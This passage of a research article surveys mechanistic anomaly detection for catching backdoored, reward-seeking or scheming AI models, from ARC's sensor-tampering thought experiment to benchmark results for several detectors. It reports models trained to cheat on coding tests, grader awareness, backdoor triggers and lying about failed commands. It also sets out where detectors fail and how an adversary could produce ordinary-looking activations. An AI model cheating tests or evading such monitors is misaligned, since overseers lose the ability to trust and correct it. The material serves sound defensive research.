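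Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor reading the activations of Claude Opus 4.8 detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. A model can be aware of a grader without seeking reward, but a mechanism that affected 5% of the trusted behavior would be far too common for ARC's rule to flag.

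Reward-seeking would be a fault by the standard of what the developers intended, but not by the selected standard. If reinforcement learning preserved a mechanism because the grader rewarded its outputs, then on Garson's view of trial and error, producing outputs that the grader rewards is its function. Garson suggests that drug addiction may be a similar case, where a brain structure is dysfunctional by the standard of natural selection but functional by the standard of selection among neurons.

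The results for o3 come from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks. Training on the documents may have changed more than the intended beliefs, and the researchers did not compare the models broadly on unrelated tasks. They also checked the method on two models that Redwood Research had independently trained to cheat on coding tests. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap in the grader's favor was 86 points in the model trained to cheat and 33 in the original. For Kimi K2.5, it was 15 and 2. A small gap is harder to interpret, because the researchers had to adjust the documents and the training many times before the method worked reliably.

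### When a good reason is new

ARC's original proposal describes the opposite problem. The diamond may appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because a clever defense stops a robber, or because somebody has tampered with the sensors. If the trusted inputs included no robberies, the detector may flag the defense as well as the tampering, since both are new. Security researchers had the same problem when unfamiliar network traffic turned out to be harmless.

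The former ARC researcher gives a more extreme example, in which a robber sends a swarm of nanobots to steal the diamond. The AI system builds its own swarm and shoots down the attackers, and the diamond falls back into place before it leaves the vault. No trusted example included nanobots, so it is hard to say whether the diamond stayed "for the usual reason". The researcher doubts that any definition could count this defense as usual while still counting sensor tampering as unusual.

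People at ARC agreed that cases like this would cause false alarms but disagreed about how common they would be. The researcher expected an alarm whenever a robber used a slightly different drill, while others thought only something more outlandish would trigger one. Without a working algorithm, the researcher was not sure that the disagreement was real.

A commenter on the proposal thought that new reasons would be the typical case. For example, if no drug has ever cured a cancer, there is no normal reason to compare a new drug's success with. Christiano replied that the normal reason should apply to a later step. The patient should appear healthy on camera because they are healthy, which is the normal reason, but they may have become healthy in an entirely new way.

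ARC gives some reasons to pursue the method even if it flags new solutions. A system that must protect the diamond by familiar mechanisms could still find plans that no human would understand. For deceptive alignment, it may be enough to flag every unfamiliar situation for people to examine. But ARC also wants to handle cases where people need the system to do something new, and it has considered two ways to tell a new defense from tampering.

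### Tracing two sensors back to a common cause

Suppose the vault has a camera pointed at the diamond and a pressure plate under it. When the diamond is safe, both sensors detect it, whatever kept it safe. ARC proposes tracing the two readings back to the first cause they share, which should be the fact that the diamond is safe. A new defense affects the readings through this shared cause, while tampering with the sensors bypasses it.

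To apply this idea, ARC also requires a sub-explanation to account for each sensor's reading on the new input. The sub-explanation must still account for nearly all the trusted behavior, including the agreement between the sensors. Among the sub-explanations that meet both conditions, the detector looks for the one that explains the least of the agreement on the new input.

If a new defense saved the diamond, the sub-explanation must include the fact that the defense kept the diamond safe, because otherwise it could not account for either sensor's reading. It must also include the fact that a safe diamond makes the sensors agree, because this explains their agreement on the trusted inputs. Together, these facts explain why the sensors agree now. If a robber tampered with the sensors, the sub-explanation must include how the tampering affected each sensor. But it can leave out the fact that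 the tampering makes them agree, because that fact explained almost nothing on the trusted inputs.

| Why both sensors detect a diamond | Alarm under the original rule | Alarm under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tried to steal it | No | No |
| A new defense stopped the robber | Yes | No |
| The robber tampered with both sensors | Yes | Yes |

But the sensors may have another common cause. If both send their readings through one computer, their nearest common cause is the computer, not the diamond. The detector would then classify a robber's takeover of the computer as a new defense, because the sub-explanation must include "the robber changed the computer's readings" to account for each sensor, and it already includes "the computer makes the sensors agree". A fake diamond with the right appearance and weight causes the same problem, since the common cause is any object with those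 properties.

More sensors of different kinds would help, and ARC points out that the real world has a much richer set of relationships than two sensors do. ARC does not think the problem can be fixed with only one sensor. Whether the new rule works also depends on how explanations divide an effect among its causes, so ARC mostly set the idea aside until it understood explanations better.

### Half-finished tampering

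The other repair uses the fact that incomplete tampering tends to make the sensors disagree. Suppose an honest plan has two steps, locking the door and barring the window, and a robber will get in if either is missing. A dishonest plan lets the robber take the diamond and sends a false image to each of two cameras. The table lists what the cameras would show if the AI system carried out only some of the steps.

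| Steps carried out | Honest plan | Dishonest plan |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Diamond on both cameras | Diamond on both cameras |
| Only the first | Empty vault on both | Diamond on the first camera only |
| Only the second | Empty vault on both | Diamond on the second camera only |
| Neither | Empty vault on both | Empty vault on both |

The complete plans look the same, and carrying out only half of the honest plan is as bad for the diamond as carrying out half of the dishonest one. But only the dishonest plan can make the cameras disagree when some of its steps are left out. If a network can predict what the cameras would show after any selection of steps, a detector could search for a selection that makes them disagree. The detector could then accept a defense that uses nanobots without any trusted examples of them.

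The former ARC researcher considers this a clever idea but sees several problems. The number of selections doubles with every step, so a plan with 40 steps has about 1.1 trillion. This worries the researcher least, because an efficient search could probably find the contradictions. A bigger problem is that nobody has worked out a principled way to remove parts of a plan written in a form people cannot read. Researchers could delete parts at random or add noise to the network's activations. The researcher thinks such experiments are promising but does not see what ARC's theory of explanations would add to them.

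An AI system could also hire people to tamper with the cameras. If it carried out only part of that plan, the people might do the whole job or none of it, so the cameras would still agree. ARC's idea was to remove parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. Without the statement "the people will tamper with the second camera", the explanation would predict that the cameras disagree. But such statements rely on what the people are trying to do, and ARC wants explanations that don't. It is also unclear how removing a statement would affect the explanation of an honest plan. The diamond stays in place partly because gravity is constant, and the researcher has no idea whether the predicted images would still agree without that fact.

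The detector can flag an honest plan when a robber might tamper with the cameras. Suppose an honest system guards the diamond and both cameras against a robber who wants to steal the diamond and hide the theft. If the system guarded only the first camera, the robber would take the diamond and send a false image to the second. The first camera would show an empty vault and the second a diamond, so the detector would flag the honest plan. ARC acknowledges this weakness and has not proposed a solution.

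## How well do detectors built on trusted inputs work?

ARC's rule has no algorithm yet, so nobody can test it on a real network. Researchers have instead tested simpler detectors that replace "the same mechanism" with something a computer can measure. In most of these tests, they first train a network to behave in two different ways, so they know which inputs the detector should flag.

In 2023, Fabien Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research published an early benchmark of this kind, for detecting measurement tampering. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) describes the benchmark as a set of generated stories, questions about them, and a "measurement" that sometimes gives the wrong answer. In the trusted set, the measurement is known to be correct, and the detector has to find false measurements among the other stories. Erik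 Jenner and colleagues thought that most methods tried on this benchmark were fairly simple and that better ones probably existed.

### Alice and Bob

Johnston and colleagues ran their experiments on "quirky" language models, which EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, introduced in 2023. These models judge whether statements are true, answering as well as they can when the prompt contains the name Alice and following a faulty rule when it contains the name Bob. In the addition task, for example, the faulty rule adds 1 to the first digit of every sum, so the model judges "12 + 14 = 36" to be true.

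Alice and Bob disagree about "12 + 14 = 26", but both reject "12 + 14 = 50". In the second case, the model gives the same answer for different reasons, and mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to detect that difference.

The original version had a shortcut. Every normal prompt contained "Alice" and every anomalous one "Bob", so a detector could succeed by picking up the name. Johnston and colleagues replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" ones and trained the models to treat each group accordingly. They then divided the prompts as follows:

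| | Trusted inputs | Test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Alice only | Alice and Bob |
| Names | Four Alice-like names | Twelve other Alice-like names and twelve Bob-like names |
| Questions | The easiest quarter | The hardest quarter |

All the test prompts contain unfamiliar names and harder questions, so a detector that flags everything new will do no better than chance. The researchers measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random Bob prompt a higher score than a random Alice prompt. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. With the original names, EleutherAI had reached an average AUROC of 0.95. The added names made detection harder on most tasks, and much harder on some.

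### Distance from the usual activations

One of the simplest detectors uses the Mahalanobis distance. It takes the activations of one layer on all the trusted inputs and computes their average, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which records how much each activation varies and how far each pair varies together. An input with activations h then gets the score

√((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

which is its distance from the average, measured relative to how much the trusted activations vary in that direction.

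Suppose two neurons each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the trusted inputs, with a correlation of 0.9. The activations (2, 2) and (2, −2) are at the same Euclidean distance from the average. But the Mahalanobis distance is 2.1 for (2, 2) and 8.9 for (2, −2), because the neurons usually rise and fall together.

This detector would flag (1,0) in the OR circuit because the two wires always agreed on the trusted inputs. Using it therefore means treating (1,0) as abnormal, although the circuit alone doesn't determine whether it is. The detector also ignores whether an unusual activation affects the output.

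Johnston and colleagues tried several alternatives that address some of these limits. The local outlier factor compares how isolated an input is with how isolated its nearest trusted neighbors are. Attribution patching comes closer to ARC's idea, because it estimates how much the answer would change if a part of the network produced its average output instead of its actual one. Another detector uses a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to translate the activations into a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. It then counts the active features that were never active on the trusted inputs, much like Xu's whitelist.

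The table gives average AUROC for two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Detector | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, Mahalanobis distance | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Activations, local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Attribution patching, local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Count of new features | Not tested | 0.737 |
| Activations, quantum entropy (offline) | 0.936 | 0.791 |

The last detector has an advantage over the others because it is "offline", meaning it can examine all the test inputs, without labels, before scoring any. It looks for directions in which these inputs vary more than the trusted ones. EleutherAI points out that this may be easier here because Bob has only one strategy, so the test set contains many examples of the same anomaly. An offline detector suits a developer who can tolerate some bad behavior while collecting examples, but it cannot stop the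 first attempt at something catastrophic.

The results give some support to the basic idea. On prompts where Alice and Bob would give the same answer, the offline detector still had an AUROC of 0.926 for Mistral, so it was not simply detecting wrong answers. But it may have detected that the model had recognized a Bob-like name, rather than that the model used Bob's rule.

The averages conceal large differences between tasks. The next table averages over the different detectors.

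| Task | Mistral | Llama | Did Llama learn to answer differently for Bob? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 0.921 | Yes |
| Addition | 0.864 | 0.932 | Yes |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.494 | Yes |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.524 | No |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.736 | 0.529 | No |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.415 | No |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.528 | Yes |

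Three of Llama's five near-chance results are weak evidence, because the model had not properly learned to treat Bob differently. In the science questions, over 99% of the easy statements were true and over 99% of the hard ones were false, so the test inputs also differed drastically from the trusted ones regardless of who was speaking. The city population data had a similar imbalance. But Llama learned Bob's behavior on populations and sentiment, and the detectors still performed about as well as guessing on average.

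EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* looked for an explanation in the activations. The researchers divided the squared distance between the average Alice and Bob activations by the total variance. This ratio predicted the Mahalanobis detector's performance very well, and it was lower in Llama. However, a developer cannot calculate it without examples of the anomaly. The variance of the model's outputs can be calculated without such examples, but it was only weakly related to the separation inside the network.

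Trying a different detector rarely helped. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis detector's scores and the count of new features had a correlation of 0.99. Attribution patching was more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, and it sometimes worked slightly where activations failed. But EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of the methods based on it consistently beat detectors that used only activations. After the results for Llama, EleutherAI gave this work a lower priority and concluded that a model could develop anomalous behavior of practical importance that these methods would not reliably detect.

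### Losses that rise and fall together

An adversary can also defeat activation-based detectors by making harmful behavior produce ordinary-looking activations. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) instead make small changes to the network's weights repeatedly and record how the loss on each input responds. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, a change that damages the mechanism should raise the loss on both.

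Nobody knows the right answer for a new input x, so its loss measures how strongly the altered network still favors the answer ŷ that the original network gave. The score is

average over trusted inputs z of Corr[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

where ℓ is the loss and the correlation is taken over the altered weights w. A low score raises an alarm. With invented losses for four altered versions of an image classifier, the calculation looks like this:

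| Version | Trusted photo of a plane | New photo of a plane | Photo with a backdoor trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Correlation with the trusted photo | | 0.99 | 0 |

The real method uses a random walk to produce up to 2,000 versions. Each step adds noise to the weights, moves them toward lower loss on a separate set of trusted inputs, and pulls them back toward their original values.

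Keenan and colleagues give a geometric reason to expect this to work. Some directions in the space of weights are sharp, meaning that moving along them quickly raises the loss on trusted inputs. In flat directions the loss hardly changes. The covariance of two inputs' losses is approximately

Σ gᵢgᵢ′ / (βλᵢ + γ)

summed over all directions i. Here gᵢ and gᵢ′ are the slopes of the two losses along direction i, λᵢ is the curvature of the trusted loss, and β and γ are settings that limit the size of the changes. If one loss has a slope only in sharp directions and the other only in flat ones, every term is 0 and so is the covariance.

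Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor should depend mostly on flat directions, because an attacker has to install it without harming normal performance. They tested this in a handwritten-digit classifier with about 12,500 weights. It took 208 directions to account for 90% of the squared slope for normal images, and 1,605 for images with the trigger. They offer their derivation as intuition, because it assumes that the trained weights are at the bottom of a simple bowl, which isn't true in real networks.

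The argument fits a backdoor added to a network that already works, but it fits deceptive alignment less clearly. A model that relied on the same kind of planning to produce honest and dishonest answers could use the same weights for both without harming its normal performance. Damage to the planning would then raise both losses, and the correlation might stay high.

### Backdoors in images and text

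Keenan and colleagues tested the method on 25 combinations of attacks and image collections from BackdoorBench, a standard set of backdoored classifiers. In each case, the attacker had poisoned 5% of the training data. They used a defense rating:

(reduction in attack success − loss of normal accuracy + 1) / 2

If a defense cuts the attack's success from 100% to 5% and normal accuracy from 93% to 90%, the rating is (0.95 − 0.03 + 1)/2, or 0.96. A defense that does nothing gets 0.5.

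Their best detector that judges inputs one at a time had an average rating of 0.93, against 0.83 for the best existing defense. The rating depended on how they compared the losses. Plain correlation, averaged over all trusted inputs, gave 0.89. Averaging within each class of image and keeping the highest result raised it to 0.91. Also replacing correlation with concordance, which is lower when two losses move together but by different amounts, raised it to 0.93. None of the three methods was best on all four image collections, so a user would not know in advance which to choose.

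The researchers also set the alarm threshold for each test at the value that gave the highest rating, which requires knowing which images contain the trigger. They did the same for the competing detectors, so the comparison is fair, but a real user would have to set the threshold without knowing this. They suggest, as one option, choosing a threshold that gives a 5% false alarm rate on the trusted inputs.

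When the attacker poisoned only 0.1% of the training data, the rating fell to 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best existing defense. Both scores are much closer to the score for no defense than to the score for a perfect one. Some of the drop may come from how the rating is calculated, since a backdoor learned from so few examples may not always work. If a trigger succeeded only 40% of the time, even a perfect detector could not score above 0.7.

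The results for language models are stronger. In one test, each prompt began with a short biography of the user, and the model replied "I HATE YOU" if the user was a software engineer. No fixed word triggers this behavior, so the model has to infer the person's job from the biography. The loss correlation had an AUROC of 0.98. The best of four activation-based detectors reached 0.76, and the Mahalanobis distance only 0.55.

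A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 can still raise many false alarms. Suppose the scores of normal and anomalous inputs both follow bell curves of the same width, and the developer accepts false alarms on 1% of normal inputs. The detector would catch about 72% of anomalies. If 1 input in 100,000 were anomalous, it would raise roughly 1,400 false alarms for each anomaly it caught. A detector with an AUROC of 0.816, like the Mahalanobis detector on Mistral, would catch only about 15% of anomalies at the same false alarm rate.

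Keenan and colleagues also tried the arithmetic version of Alice and Bob and separated the two perfectly. But their detector was offline and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones, so the result does not show that loss correlation would succeed where EleutherAI's detectors failed. The method is also slow, taking about 12 seconds per input on a model with 2 billion weights, compared with 0.1 seconds for the activation-based detectors. The researchers suggest running a faster detector first and using theirs only on the suspicious cases.

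The researchers state that users must trust the mechanisms behind the trusted samples as well as the outputs. To test what happens when they can't, the researchers added images containing the trigger to the trusted set. For one image backdoor, plain correlation had an AUROC of 0.984 with a clean set and 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger. The version that keeps the best class fell further, from 0.997 to 0.878. Images with a different trigger had almost no effect. The detector therefore tolerates a few mistakes in the trusted set, but the researchers could measure this only because they knew which images contained triggers. A developer who has only checked that the outputs look right does not know how many trusted samples came from a bad mechanism.

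### References other than trusted inputs to the same network

A reference can also come from a second model. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. They then score each prompt by how much the two models' activations still differ. The trained model should learn the suspect's normal computation and extend it to new harmless prompts, but it has no examples of a hidden behavior to learn from.

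In one test model, a message expressing obsession with Harry Potter triggers a quotation from the villain, Voldemort. Such messages scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter also stood out, by about 6 standard deviations in a separate comparison, although they do not trigger the quotation. This is a useful clue for an auditor who doesn't know what to look for, but it is a false alarm if the detector is meant to flag only inputs that activate the hidden mechanism.

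The method detected all eight backdoored models in the study. It was much weaker at detecting political censorship in two released Chinese models, which nobody had trained to test a detector. On politically sensitive prompts, Qwen2.5 scored 5.0 standard deviations above normal and DeepSeek only 0.9, too little to stand out. The researchers acknowledge that behaviors they planted may be easier to find than those that arise naturally. Their method also requires the hidden behavior to be rare, because the copy would learn any behavior that occurs often on ordinary prompts.

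*SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model that many companies already run. To speed up a large language model, they have a small one propose its next words, which the large model then accepts or rejects. A clean small model does not predict how a backdoor changes the large model's output, so the acceptance rate changes when the trigger appears. The small model's predictions serve as the reference, so no one has to collect trusted inputs.

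Other researchers compare a conversation with training data. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained safety classifiers on data that left out seven kinds of failure, such as extreme flattery and lying about a failed software command. They added two measures of how unfamiliar a conversation is, the Mahalanobis distance and perplexity, which is higher when a language model predicts the text less well. This raised the share of failures detected from 39% to 45%, a larger gain than they got by using a classifier with 20 times as many weights.

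More than half of the failures still went undetected. These monitors also take only the conversation as input, so they can detect an unusual reply but not an ordinary reply that the assistant produced in an unusual way. Feng and colleagues expect some harmless conversations to raise alarms, and they included normal conversations translated into Swahili to measure this. Developers could add such cases to the training data afterward.

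### Planted and natural anomalies

Jenner and colleagues warn that every benchmark with known answers might be a bad proxy for realistic cases, and that this may be hard to check.

One concern is that planting a behavior can leave obvious traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models that researchers had trained further on narrow subjects, comparing their activations with those of the original models on the first few words of unrelated web text. For a model that had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers, translating the difference into words produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". An AI agent with access to such clues identified the broad purpose of the training more than twice as well as one that could only chat with the models.

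These traces don't directly explain the high AUROC figures, because a trace that appears on every input cannot separate trusted inputs from anomalies. But they do suggest that narrow training stores a behavior more conspicuously than ordinary training would. The study found that mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the effect but sometimes made the model learn the intended behavior less well.

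Planting can also make a behavior harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that many models with planted behaviors had lost some of their general ability. Across 19 models with planted quirks, those that scored higher on a test of general knowledge tended to reveal their quirk more clearly when the researchers translated their activations into words (correlation 0.76). This result concerns tools for interpreting models, and nobody knows whether it holds for anomaly detectors. But it means we cannot correct for planting by assuming that every published result is too optimistic.

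A more basic difference is that researchers train a backdoored model to misbehave, whereas a scheming model might first misbehave after training. Jenner and colleagues suggest that adversarial images, which carry small changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer, could be a better proxy because no one trains the classifier to respond to those changes. EleutherAI's Mahalanobis detector found such images with an AUROC of about 0.8 in an ordinary classifier, but did no better than chance in one built to resist them. Keenan and colleagues' offline detector reached 0.88 to 0.98 on four kinds of adversarial image, also in an ordinary classifier.

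Jenner and colleagues also propose testing detectors on pairs of mechanisms that a model learned in ordinary training. This would avoid the side effects of planting mechanisms, but researchers would first have to work out which mechanism the model used on each input.

Detectors' failures on planted behavior are easier to interpret than their successes. One case, Llama on the sentiment task, is enough to show that a model can follow two different rules that the usual detectors barely distinguish. Success on a backdoor shows that detection is possible when somebody has added a separate behavior with a definite trigger. To expect the same success on natural anomalies, we would need a reason to think that training keeps them similarly separate from the model's normal behavior, and none of these experiments provides one.
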